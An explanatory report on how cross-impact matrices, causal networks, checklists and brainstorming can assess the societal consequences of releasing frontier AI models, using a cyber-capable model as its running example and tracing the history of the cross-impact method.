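# Cross-Impact and Causal-Network Methods for Assessing the Societal Consequences of Frontier AI Releases

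## Release decisions and the methods for tracing their consequences

Cross-impact matrices and causal networks help analysts think through decisions whose consequences affect one another. In a cross-impact matrix, analysts record how each event would change the likelihood of every other event on their list. In a causal network, they draw the events as points and join causes to effects with arrows. Analysts have applied these tools to subjects including electricity grids and humanoid robots, and more recently to artificial intelligence.

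When AI developers finish a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, they face a release decision, which is the choice to deploy the model widely, deploy it with restrictions, delay it or withhold it. Few people in the field dispute that developers should study the consequences first. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 98% agreed at least somewhat that companies trying to build human-level AI should assess the risks before they deploy a model. An impact assessment is a documented study of this kind, covering a project's effects on people and society before it goes ahead. There is much less agreement on how to do one well.

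In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, over nine months, starting with a weaker version and looking for problems between releases. OpenAI called this staged release. The term has since become vaguer, according to *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Hosted services, in the middle, let people use a model over the internet while the developer keeps the model and can cut off a user. Towards the open end, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody can recall them.

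In 2026 developers mixed these options, mostly because of what their models could do to computer security. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not put it on general sale. It gave the model to eleven outside launch partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to its *Project Glasswing*. The eventual goal was to deploy such models safely at scale, according to the announcement that Willison, a software developer, quoted on his blog, so withholding the model differed little from delaying it. OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before its release because the model had triggered safety protocols, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. It then planned a broad release in which only a limited group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities,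 according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

### A model that finds software flaws

A developer that has just trained a frontier model unusually good at finding software flaws can release it to everyone, offer it first to vetted security teams, hold it back for some months, or keep it in-house. Attackers may use the model to break into systems, while defenders may use it to find and patch the same flaws. Rivals may release similar models, and governments may restrict access.

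The example closely resembles a real case. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) describes GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI offered to a small group of approved customers in November 2026. Researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits (code that turns a flaw into an attack) for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. A list of these flaws would help defenders fix them, but it would also help attackers exploit them.

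Who benefits from a release depends heavily on timing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to model the race between attackers and defenders over software flaws. Defenders have to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it, while attackers only have to find the flaw and build an exploit. Once a patch ships, attackers can often locate the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one. Giving both sides the same model at the same time speeds up both but still leaves attackers with fewer steps. In the game, defenders do better when they get the model first, which neither public release nor a complete embargo allows. Some of the inputs come from language models standing in for a panel of experts, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for how long a head start should last.

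A head start is worth little if attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only the people who have no substitute for it. A well-funded attacker might steal the weights, train an imitation on the model's answers, or use a rival's release. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project probably has none of these options. In Commey's baseline, which rests on assumed rates, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders need about 1.43, so restriction leaves the attackers ahead. Restriction can still be the better policy, because open release also equips opportunists who would never have looked for a substitute.

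Much of the practical disagreement is about these speeds. In *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, OpenAI says it aims to equip trusted defenders before attackers deploy offensive AI at scale. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues against restrictive policies of all kinds, on the grounds that models with downloadable weights are only a few months behind closed ones and that attackers have good reason to avoid a closed model whose staff watch for abuse. Saxe therefore wants strong cyber abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring. If the gap is a few months, a long vetting process uses up most of the time it was meant to give defenders.

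Governments also respond to release decisions, and their responses change the consequences. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos to roughly 70 more companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Limiting access lowers the chance of a leak but leaves fewer defenders with the model. For Mythos, most of the problem is whether the attacks or the defensive benefits arrive first, and an assessor who rates both the attack risk and the defensive benefit "high" has not addressed that.

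### Four ways to write the example down

Koessler and Schuett follow the international standard ISO 31000, which divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Identification means finding the risks, and analysis means understanding their causes, consequences and likelihood. In evaluation, the organisation decides whether it can accept a risk or must act on it. The methods below help with different steps, though in practice people use most of them for more than one.

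A checklist is a fixed set of questions or risk categories that assessors work through one at a time. For example, they might record that a model could seriously help someone attack computer systems, that it has defensive uses, that its release might provoke competitors, and that the legal team needs to check whether any law applies. A checklist can also include decision rules, such as an instruction to consult management after a particular answer, but it does not connect the answers to one another.

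A brainstorm about the same release would produce a longer and odder list: ransomware gangs, hospitals with a backlog of patches, a foreign laboratory copying the model, new export rules, and security analysts out of work. The list would depend on who took part. A participant may well point out that the patch backlog makes the ransomware worse, but that connection is lost unless the note-taker writes it down.

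In a cross-impact matrix, the assessors have to consider every pair of events. They might fill in the example as follows, with a plus where the row event makes the column event more likely, a minus where it makes the column event less likely, and a zero where it makes little difference.

| If this happens | Widespread attacks | Fast patching | Rival release | Government restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
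| Widespread attacks | | + | 0 | + |
| Fast patching | − | | 0 | − |
| Rival release | + | + | | + |
| Government restriction | − | − | − | |

Assessors can replace the signs with probabilities or with scores, for instance from −3 to 3. In a variant called cross-impact balances, each factor can take several states. Government policy, for example, might be "no new rules", "voluntary vetting" or "licensing". The assessors score how far each state promotes or hinders each state of the other factors. An algorithm then searches for combinations of states in which no factor is under pressure to move to a different state.

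The minus sign for the effect of fast patching on attacks combines two opposite effects. A patch protects everyone who installs it, but it also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then exploit it on machines without the patch. A causal network gives each effect its own path. Both paths run from "patch shipped" to "attacks", one through "machines protected" and the other through "flaw revealed". Other arrows run from "release" to both "attackers have the model" and "defenders have the model", and from "attacks" to "government restriction".

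A causal network can be a loose causal map or a stricter Bayesian network. A causal map is a diagram of events joined by arrows from cause to effect, usually without numbers. It may contain loops, such as when attacks prompt a restriction, which reduces access and so leads to fewer attacks. A Bayesian network has no loops, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. Assessors could include the restriction loop in a Bayesian network only by splitting it by date, so that attacks in spring lead to a restriction in summer, which affects attacks in autumn.

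### Probabilities, experts and causes

The entries in a matrix or a Bayesian network are often conditional probabilities. P(A|B) is the probability of A given that B has occurred, and it can differ from P(B|A). A government will probably restrict a model after a wave of break-ins at hospitals, so P(restriction | attacks) is high. P(attacks | restriction) may be much lower, because governments also act for other reasons. The White House objection to wider Mythos access, for example, cited computing capacity as well as security. The rules of probability link the two numbers, and people who estimate them separately can easily break those rules.

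Hardly any of these numbers can come from past frequencies, because frontier releases are few and each model differs from the last. Assessors instead use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or scores from experts. Koessler and Schuett note that OpenAI consulted professional forecasters before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and that the forecasters predicted a delay would reduce competitive pressure among developers. One widely used form of elicitation is the Delphi technique, in which experts answer the same questions separately and give their reasons. The organisers circulate the answers without names, the experts revise theirs, and the cycle repeats, typically for two to four rounds. For near-term forecasts and estimates of known quantities, Delphi panels are usually more accurate than both the average of individual guesses and an unstructured group discussion.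 Koessler and Schuett found only one study of long-range accuracy, a 30-year exercise on the American mental health profession in which participants judged 14 of 18 scenarios correctly.

Experts can agree that two events go together without knowing why. By late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a programme that gave vetted defenders access to stronger cyber abilities. One company's programme may have pushed the others to start theirs, or all three may have been responding to the same market, which Shao describes as close to doubling in a year. If they were responding to the market, demand would be a confounder, a common cause that makes two events go together although neither causes the other. In either case, a matrix entry that gives one company's programme a higher probability when another company has one would be correct as a forecast. But a developer who wants to know whether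 holding back its own programme would slow its rivals needs to know which explanation is true.

That developer is asking about an intervention, which means setting a variable by choice, written do(X), rather than observing its value. OpenAI's pause of Astra shows the difference. An outsider who learns that a company has paused a model should become more worried about the model, because companies tend to pause the dangerous ones, but pausing a model does not make it more dangerous. Observing a pause can therefore raise the estimated probability of attacks even when imposing one would lower it, and a release decision needs the probability under do(pause). Koessler and Schuett describe cross-impact analysis as establishing correlations and causal mapping as establishing causal influences. An arrow in a causal map is still only a claim that one thing causes another, and it may be wrong because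 of a confounder that nobody considered.

### Coherence, coverage and accuracy

A method can improve an assessment in three separate respects: coherence, coverage and accuracy. An assessment is coherent if its judgements do not contradict one another, has good coverage if it does not miss important consequences, and is accurate if its judgements turn out right.

Assessors might judge that a rival will very probably release a similar model this year, that attackers would almost certainly get the capability from it, and that attackers are unlikely to have the capability by the end of the year. These judgements are inconsistent, but the assessors could miss this if they appear pages apart on a checklist. A method that compares the judgements directly will reveal the inconsistency, but not which judgement to change. The assessors could restore coherence either by deciding that attackers will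 have the capability or by lowering their estimate of the chance of a rival release. Coherent judgements can still be wrong, as they would be if the assessors lowered that estimate and the rival published its model in March.

Commey's model illustrates the same point at larger scale. Its equations are consistent for any inputs. But when Commey ran it on thousands of combinations of values for thirteen inputs, each of the four release policies was best for some combinations, and how often each was best depended strongly on the range of values allowed. Consistent reasoning narrows the choice very little without good estimates of how fast attackers and defenders find substitutes and how much harm opportunists do.

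A forecaster can also be nearly right about attacks, patching and rivals while giving conditional probabilities that are inconsistent with one another. Judgements that were all exactly right would be coherent, since facts do not contradict one another, but no assessor is right about everything. There is a theoretical case that making forecasts consistent improves their accuracy. Koessler and Schuett think cross-impact analysis might improve accuracy, but they looked for empirical studies of its accuracy and found none.

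Even a flawless matrix contains only the events that someone put into it. An assessment of Mythos built around attackers, defenders and rivals could have been coherent and accurate on every entry and still have left out a government's objection to the computing capacity that wider access would take. Adding events to a matrix takes much more work than adding them to a brainstormed list, where a new item doesn't have to be related to the others. Four events make twelve pairs to judge, while twenty make 380, and experts who tire as they work through 380 pairs are likely to contradict themselves more often. Even the events that are included may not show up in the results, because software for cross-impact analysis usually concentrates on the most likely scenarios, which can hide a rare catastrophe that the experts had listed.

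The standards also differ in how soon anyone can apply them. A developer can check an assessment for contradictions on the day it is finished, and can partly test its coverage by asking a second group to draw up its own list and comparing the two. It can test accuracy only after events have unfolded, and then only for some of the judgements, because a developer that releases its model in September cannot observe what would have happened if it had waited until spring.

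## Checklists and brainstorming in AI impact assessment

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues note in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) that by 2021 developers could choose from 38 distinct methods of AI impact assessment. Many of these are checklists or templates, and teams often brainstorm to fill them in. A cross-impact matrix or a causal network takes more work, so it is worth using only if it improves on these methods.

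### Microsoft's template, question by question

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is a 17-page form that a product team completes before development, then reviews at least once a year and before each new release stage. In section 1, the team describes the system's purpose and features, its planned release dates, the countries and languages it will serve, and how it relates to other products. In the last question (1.8), the team lists the system's intended uses.

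The team repeats section 2 for each intended use. It first explains why the system suits the use (2.1), then lists each stakeholder's potential benefits and harms in a table (2.2). It identifies the people who will oversee the system, who will use its outputs to make decisions, or who might not realise that they are dealing with an AI (2.3). It also identifies the demographic groups that might get worse service, fewer opportunities or demeaning treatment (2.4). Finally, it answers four multiple-choice questions about the maturity of the technology, the complexity of the task, the role of humans and the complexity of the setting (2.5 to 2.8).

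Section 3 covers adverse impacts. The team lists restricted uses, unsupported uses and known limitations (3.1 to 3.3), and describes how predictable failures and misuse would affect stakeholders (3.4 and 3.5). It then answers yes-or-no questions about whether the system could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, injure someone, or threaten human rights (3.6). Section 4 covers data. In section 5, the team copies every harm it has found into one table, with the relevant company standard and possible mitigations (5.1), marks which standards apply (5.2) and obtains reviewers' signatures (5.3).

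Some of these answers link causes to effects. Question 3.4 connects a failure to the people it would hurt, and question 5.1 connects a harm to a possible remedy. But the form has no field for recording that one harm makes another more likely, or that a remedy makes a different harm worse. In question 3.6, Microsoft says human rights are "interdependent and interrelated", but the form provides a single yes-or-no box for all of them. A different form, Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, has room for trade-off decisions, which are one kind of link.

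The instructions in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) also keep harms separate, by having teams brainstorm them for one stakeholder at a time. The worked example is a hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay. The imaginary team notes that staff may not understand the predictions and would then struggle to make decisions, so patients would get worse care. This causal chain is short enough to fit in the row for surgery patients.

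Connections between rows are harder to record. The hospital uses the same predictions to allocate beds and schedule nurses. If the system underestimates how long patients will stay, the hospital could run short of beds and nurses in the same week, which is worse than either shortage alone. Because the guide treats bed allocation and nurse scheduling as separate intended uses, the team would complete section 2 twice, with no obvious place to record that one error causes both shortages.

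The form suits a frontier model less well than a hospital scheduler. For a technology with many possible uses, the guide recommends listing one or a few examples. Its ten prompts for finding stakeholders include malicious actors and regulators, but not competitors. A team assessing a model that finds software flaws would therefore probably record attackers and defenders, but could easily forget that a rival might release a similar model. Microsoft does not rely on the template alone, however. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* response lists impact assessments alongside threat modelling, incident response and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

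### A completed form

In *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, Whitman, Atkinson and Garland completed the template for a pilot chatbot that answered questions about New Zealand government services. Officials released the document under a freedom-of-information law after blacking out the table of stakeholder harms. The sign-off section is blank, so the document may be a draft.

The visible answers contradict one another. In question 2.3 the team wrote that members of the public might use the chatbot's outputs to make decisions about themselves, their families and their businesses. But in question 5.2 it marked the standard for systems that inform decisions as not applicable, reasoning that nobody should make a decision based on the output alone. It marked the standard on telling users they are dealing with an AI as not applicable in 2.3 but applicable in 5.2. In section 3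 the team mentioned incorrect answers, and users who trick the chatbot into producing harmful or defamatory text. The summary table should list all the harms, but it contains only "Outputs containing biased information".

In the first two problems, the team gave different answers to nearly the same question a few pages apart. In the third, it did not carry known harms forward to the page that reviewers are most likely to read. Software that copied answers from one section to the next would fix the inconsistent answers with little effort. A cross-impact matrix would not have prevented any of the three problems, so it would be unfair to count them as evidence for more elaborate methods.

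### What a checklist is good for

The International Science Council's *A guide for policy-makers* contains a much broader checklist, intended for governments as well as developers. Its more than 70 criteria range from mental health and public education to energy use and the balance of power between states. They include whether a system could stir competition between nations and whether rules could develop in separate blocs that hinder cooperation, so an assessor who worked through the list would at least have to think about foreign reactions to a release. The Council suggests using the list as a foundation for the assessments that the EU's AI Act requires.

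The Council argues that checklists are likely to improve decisions because they make assessors consider every domain, even if some can be quickly dismissed. Checklists are also quick to complete. A small group could give first answers to 70 questions in a day or two, whereas a full matrix of 70 events would require 4,830 judgements. Different teams can answer the same questions about different models, which makes the results easy to compare. An auditor can see at once which answers are missing, and the contradictions in the GovGPT form are easy to find because the questions are numbered and have fixed wording.

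Like Microsoft's template, the Council's checklist leaves most connections to the assessor. The criterion on automation of human work includes a question about "downstream consequences", so a diligent assessor could trace a chain from there. Commenters on an earlier draft pointed out that some topics, such as disinformation, belong in several categories. Disinformation now appears under both individual wellbeing and geopolitics, but assessors have no instruction to relate the two answers.

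It is also easy to complete a checklist without thinking. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible-AI procedures, and interviewed staff. Most of the data scientists ignored the assessment templates. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation in a design template, and a developer said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to. Another team filled in its templates after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied.

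These findings come from a single organisation, though Nahar and colleagues cite similar findings from others. Fixed questions make blank answers easy to spot, but careless answers look much like careful ones. This problem would probably be worse with a matrix, because it has far more entries and a hasty "+1" looks the same as one that experts debated for an hour.

### Brainstorming with and without AI

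Brainstorming can turn up consequences that the people who wrote the checklist never considered. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, compared teams that brainstormed with and without help from a language model. They ran ten workshops with a total of 54 researchers, private-sector workers and students. Teams assessed either a chatbot companion for emotional support or a medical system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant.

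The teams used three brainstorming methods. In free-form brainstorming, participants put notes on a blank canvas. In empathy mapping, they chose a stakeholder and wrote down what that person would see, hear, say, do, think and feel. In a futures wheel, they put the product in the centre, wrote its direct consequences in a ring around it, then added the consequences of those in two outer rings. With each method, the teams then sorted their notes into benefits, risks and neutral effects, grouped them, and proposed mitigations.

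A futures wheel is a brainstorm that records how consequences are linked. It amounts to a tree-shaped causal map, because each consequence in an outer ring follows from one further in. For the model that finds software flaws, participants could write "attacks" in the first ring and "government restriction" in the second. The wheel has no natural place to show how the restriction would then affect the attacks, or how a rival release would affect several branches at once.

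The AI assistant ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that was already dated when the paper appeared. It offered hints, suggested and grouped ideas, and found real incidents, but only when participants asked. Five raters who worked in law or AI engineering then scored each benefit, risk and mitigation for qualities such as plausibility, likelihood and novelty. The participants rated their own confidence, anxiety and sense of control before and after the session. The teams produced the following numbers of ideas:

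| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

Teams with the assistant produced 48% more ideas about the chatbot. Govers and colleagues report a 22% increase for the kidney system, but the increase calculated from their counts is about 41%. Most of the extra ideas were benefits and mitigations. The number of risks rose by a fifth for the chatbot and by only four risks for the kidney system, which is a modest gain for an assessor mainly worried about missing a harm.

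The raters found the assisted teams' chatbot risks somewhat more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 on a five-point scale). For the kidney system, they found no significant difference in plausibility, but the assisted teams' risks were more specific to the product and their mitigations were more effective. Participants were more confident with the assistant when assessing the chatbot (3.80 against 3.03 out of five), but not when assessing the kidney system. Confidence is a doubtful benefit, because a team can feel surer of its assessment without having made a better one.

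Fewer than a quarter of the assisted teams' ideas came directly from the AI. Govers and colleagues observed that the risks people identified were more systemic and longer-term, while the AI's were mostly about what the model could or could not do. This matters for a release decision because the reactions of rivals and governments are systemic effects, which the assistant tended not to suggest. Participants preferred to use it to organise notes or when they ran out of ideas. One said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

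Govers and colleagues also report that the two structured methods clearly outperformed the blank canvas, so they left the canvas out of the kidney workshops. But the design implies only one workshop for each combination of product, method and AI help. One unusually talkative or knowledgeable team could account for much of any difference, so the results need repeating with more teams.

Of the three standards, the study mainly measured coverage, and only roughly, because a longer list may still omit the most important consequence. The raters' plausibility and likelihood scores do not show accuracy, because they are opinions about the future that nobody has compared with events. Nobody checked whether a team's ideas contradicted one another.

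### Tools that show people examples of harm

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes three earlier tools meant to improve coverage by giving assessors examples to react to. AHA! uses a language model to write examples of how a system could harm particular stakeholders. Farsight finds reports of past incidents that resemble the application a developer is building, and helps the developer explore its possible uses, stakeholders and harms. BLIP gathers and summarises undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles.

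There is little evidence of how these tools would work in an organisation. Govers and colleagues reviewed eight AI tools for impact assessment, including AHA! and Farsight, and found that all of them supported individuals and none was designed for a team to think together. Nahar and colleagues caution that people who volunteer to test such tools probably care about the subject already, so a good result may not carry over to co-workers who don't.

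They ran their own study with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no prior commitment to responsible AI. Some read ordinary generated stories about harm, similar to those in earlier work, and others read stories designed to be surprising and severe. In one surprising story, a maintenance system learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing repairs until the lift traps a disabled employee and the publicity leads to an investigation. Readers of the surprising stories spent ten times as long identifying harms and found five times as many new categories of harm. The study did not test accuracy, and severe, surprising stories might well lead people to overestimate dramatic harms.

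RiskLens adds a more systematic way to choose the examples. It holds records of 2,034 AI incidents and compares each with a new product on eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. An incident scores higher for each matching feature and for a description similar to the product's, and the assessor sees the five highest-scoring incidents. For a digital wallet, RiskLens picked out a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations, whereas comparing descriptions alone had picked out a dispute about training data for an image generator.

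In tests, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, preferred the RiskLens choice to the choice based on descriptions alone in 86.2% of 246 comparisons. But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores that RiskLens learned from, so the judge and the system may share blind spots. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86%. In a separate study, 21 people drew up a plan for assessing a product, used RiskLens, and revised the plan. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the survey, including completeness. The study had no control group, and people who spend an hour or more on a plan would probably rate it higher afterwards even without a tool. It therefore offers weak evidence on coverage and none on coherence or accuracy.

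Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, come closer to recording causes. They start with five kinds of bias that can enter an AI system, such as training data that leaves out part of the population, or use in a setting the system wasn't designed for. For each bias, they write a short scenario about medical diagnosis or hiring and ask people and a language model which harms could follow. They compile the answers into a matrix of the harms associated with each bias, for each kind of stakeholder. The patterns differed between diagnosis and hiring, which suggests that a general list of harms would miss some of them.

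Unlike a cross-impact matrix, this matrix links sources to harms but never one harm to another, so it contains no chains longer than one step. Tantalaki and colleagues stress that harms arise from several factors together and that assessors cannot fully anticipate them by considering a bias in isolation. The matrix entries are also perceptions, which are useful for coverage but do not establish causes.

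### Environmental forecasts that someone checked

None of these AI studies compared an assessment with what happened afterwards. The best evidence on that comes from environmental impact assessment, which American agencies have practised since a 1970 law required it for major federal projects. They wrote 10,475 impact statements in the first decade. Yet *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, published by EIANZ, the professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, reports that only a handful of studies have tried to verify the field's predictions.

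One of the earliest studies of forecasts in environmental impact statements is Paul Culhane's conference paper in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). Culhane's team found 1,105 forecasts in 29 statements about highways, buildings, energy plants, water projects and public land. About 40% of the forecasts concerned social effects. Almost two-thirds were purely verbal, and fewer than a quarter contained a number for the predicted effect. Only one included a numerical probability. For most of the others, readers had to infer the likelihood from words such as "will" or "could".

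The team then looked for evidence on 239 of the predicted impacts, using official records and 120 interviews. It had planned to compare trends statistically before and after each project, but the forecasts were too vague and the data too uneven, so it rated the impacts case by case. Only 30% were clearly close to the forecast. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was vague and therefore hard to contradict. Relatively few forecasts were plainly wrong.

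Culhane also measured coverage, which is rare. The interviewers asked people who knew the projects which significant effects the statements had missed, and found even fewer of these than inaccurate forecasts. This is a good result for conventional assessment, although the team aimed for only about five years of evidence after each project, and indirect effects can take longer to appear. In the same volume, Larry Thompson and Wayne Wetzel examine the 1850s government surveys for a railway across the United States. The surveyors compared gradients, snow depth, fuel and cost, but did not mention that the railway might help bring the bison close to extinction.

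A later British audit gives a more favourable figure. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 projects and could test 488 of them (56%). They judged 79% of the tested predictions accurate or nearly accurate, which is 44% of all 865.

Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments* reports that R. C. Buckley reviewed 181 Australian impact statements in 1991 and found their predictions less than 50% accurate. This figure deserves less weight than the other two audits because the magazine takes it from another author, and it is unclear whether fewer than half of the predictions were right or the predicted quantities were typically off by a wide margin.

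The ordinary methods were respectably accurate in these audits, but AI assessors cannot assume that theirs will be as accurate. Engineers had built many roads and power stations before they wrote the statements that Culhane studied, whereas frontier releases have few precedents. Vague predictions are a problem in both fields. GovGPT's summary lists only one harm, biased outputs, and gives no rate, affected group or date, so hardly any evidence could show that the team was wrong.

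Assessors can write testable forecasts on a checklist if asked to, such as a 30% chance that criminals will use the released model in an attack on a hospital within six months. In a cross-impact matrix with numerical entries, or in a Bayesian network, they have to supply probabilities, which an auditor can later compare with events if the assessors also define the events and set dates. Conditional probabilities are harder to audit. If assessors estimate an 80% chance of government restrictions after a wave of attacks, and no such wave comes, an auditor can't test the estimate.

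## The first cross-impact matrices, 1966 to the 1970s

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the cross-impact method in 1966, partly in response to the criticism that Delphi panels asked experts about future events one at a time even though most events affect one another. Their first version was a card game called Future. Kaiser Aluminum, an American metals company, gave away thousands of copies as a promotion, as Gordon (1994) recalls in *Cross-Impact Method*.

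Each card described an event and gave its probability. A player rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened and, if it did, turned the card over. The back listed the effects on other events, with a brief reason for each. For example, event 12 might become 10% more likely and event 53 15% less likely. By the end, the players had one pile of cards for events that had happened and another for events that had not. They could also "invest" in an event to make it more likely. Sometimes the best move was to invest in a different event that would lead to the one they wanted.

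The result of a single game depends heavily on the die. In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, wrote a program at the University of California, Los Angeles, that played the game over and over and counted how often each event occurred.

### The 1968 formula

Gordon and Hayward scored each event's influence on every other event from −10 to +10. Whenever an event occurred in a play, the program updated the probabilities of the events it had not yet decided. Schindler (1979) sets out the formula in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, a master's thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Rearranged, and with the scores divided by ten, it is:

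P′ = P + s × (T − t)/T × P(1 − P)

P is the event's probability before the update and P′ its probability afterwards. The score s is positive if the event that has just occurred promotes this one and negative if it inhibits it. T is the length of the forecast period and t is the time at which the first event occurs, so an early event has more effect than a late one. (Schindler prints the signs for promoting and inhibiting the other way round, but the numerical example in the thesis only works with these.)

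Suppose widespread attacks have a 30% chance of occurring over two years, and a rival release after six months makes them more likely, with a strength of 0.8. Their probability rises to 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.21, or about 43%.

Gordon and Hayward chose the formula because it was convenient and seemed intuitively right, and they invited others to try alternatives. Selwyn Enzer, who also worked on the method in its early years, objected that it limits how much an event's probability can change. At full strength, it can raise a probability of 50% to 75%, but it can raise 20% only to 36%, and 2% to less than 4%. This would be a serious fault in an assessment of a frontier release, because much of the concern is about events that are very unlikely now but could become common.

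Enzer also criticised the program for leaving the probabilities of other events unchanged when an event failed to occur. Suppose experts put the probability of attacks at 30%, having already allowed for a 60% chance of a rival release, and would raise it to 45% if the release happened. When the program simulates the release first, it uses 45% in six plays out of ten and 30% in the rest, which averages 39%. The extra nine points come from counting the rival's release twice. To keep the average at 30%, the program would have to lower the probability of attacks to 7.5% whenever the rival did not release.

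### The Minuteman run

Gordon and Hayward tried the program on a forecast and on a past decision, the American deployment of Minuteman, a long-range nuclear missile. For the Minuteman case, they listed relevant events and developments from published literature, interviews with experts and their own opinions. They then estimated the probability and date of each event themselves, along with the direction and strength of its influence on each of the others. They also marked which events had to come before others, so that the program would process those first. The program ran the matrix 1,000 times.

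Ranking the events by their final probabilities produced a sequence that Gordon and Hayward found plausible, although they recognised that other sequences were just as consistent. By 1968 the missiles had been in service for several years, and the people choosing the inputs knew it. The run could therefore show that the program turns a reasonable account of the past into reasonable numbers, but not that analysts using the method before the decision would have foreseen it. Those analysts might have left out an important event or scored its influence differently.

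Even a correct forecast of one decision, made in advance, would be weak evidence that the method works. If a matrix puts the chance of deployment at 70% and deployment follows, forecasters who said 55% or 90% can claim the same success. A better test would cover many decisions, fix the inputs beforehand, and check whether the final probabilities matched outcomes better than the experts' initial ones. The method assumes that, at least in some applications, people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than the probabilities of single events. Gordon wrote in 1994 that this assumption was still unproved.

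In the transport forecast, fast underground trains gained more probability than any other new form of travel, and Gordon and Hayward suggested that changing customer preferences, social customs and technology might favour them. Schindler considers this explanation an elaborate way of restating the gain. The program adds up many small influences, and the total does not show which of them mattered.

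### The odds-ratio version

Later versions replaced the 1968 formula with odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 25% chance is odds of 0.33, and a 60% chance is odds of 1.5. If one event raises another from 25% to 60%, it multiplies the odds by 4.5. The full procedure, as Gordon describes it, runs as follows:

1. Experts estimate the probability that each event will occur by a given date.
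2. For each pair, they estimate the new probability of one event if the other occurs.
3. The program converts these estimates into odds ratios. It also calculates a ratio for the case in which the influencing event does not occur.
4. It picks an event at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The event occurs if the number is below its probability.
5. It multiplies the odds of the other events by the matching ratios.
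6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until it has decided every event, which completes one play.
7. It plays the matrix many times. The share of plays in which an event occurs is that event's final probability.
8. To test a policy, the analyst changes the inputs that the policy would affect, runs the matrix again and compares the results.

Odds ratios remove the limit that Enzer objected to. An influence that multiplies the odds by 20 raises a 20% chance to 83%, whereas the old formula could raise it only to 36%. Enzer assumed that each ratio stays the same regardless of what has already happened in the play. That assumption can fail badly when one event duplicates the effect of another. Suppose attacks have a 10% chance and each rival release multiplies their odds by five. One release raises the chance to 36%, and a second raises it to 74%. But if the second model gives attackers nothing new, the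 chance should stay at 36%.

The number of plays matters too. Schindler cites a study by Johnson that found the results settled after about 50 plays. Computer time was expensive then, and some demonstrations used as few as 20. With 50 plays, chance alone typically moves a 20% probability by five or six points, which is enough to hide the effect of many policies. With 1,000 plays, the typical error is just over one point, and a laptop can now run far more than that in seconds.

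Gordon demonstrates a policy test on five events in the chemical industry. Two of them, more government intervention in innovation and a declining return on conventional research, each have an initial probability of 20%. In the experts' matrix, declining returns have a 40% probability if the government intervenes. Yet when Gordon makes intervention certain and reruns the matrix, their probability rises only to 29%.

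The random order explains the difference. In about half the plays, the program decides the research returns before it reaches the government intervention, so the intervention comes too late to affect them. The result should fall roughly halfway between 20% and 40%. Gordon reports eight such effects from two tests, and all eight are within one percentage point of the halfway mark. A developer that tested a delayed release this way would see about half the effect its experts had predicted. Deciding the policy first in every play would fix this. Gordon and Hayward did much the same in 1968 with events that had to come before others.

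Enzer also proposed a way to read the matrix without running it. Adding up the entries in an event's row, ignoring their signs, shows how much it affects the other events. Adding up the entries in its column, with their signs, is meant to show how easily the other events affect it, but positive and negative influences cancel out. In the matrix for the model that finds software flaws, the column for widespread attacks has two minuses and a plus, and the column for a rival release has one minus and two zeros. Both columns add up to −1, although three events affect the attacks and only one affects the rival release.

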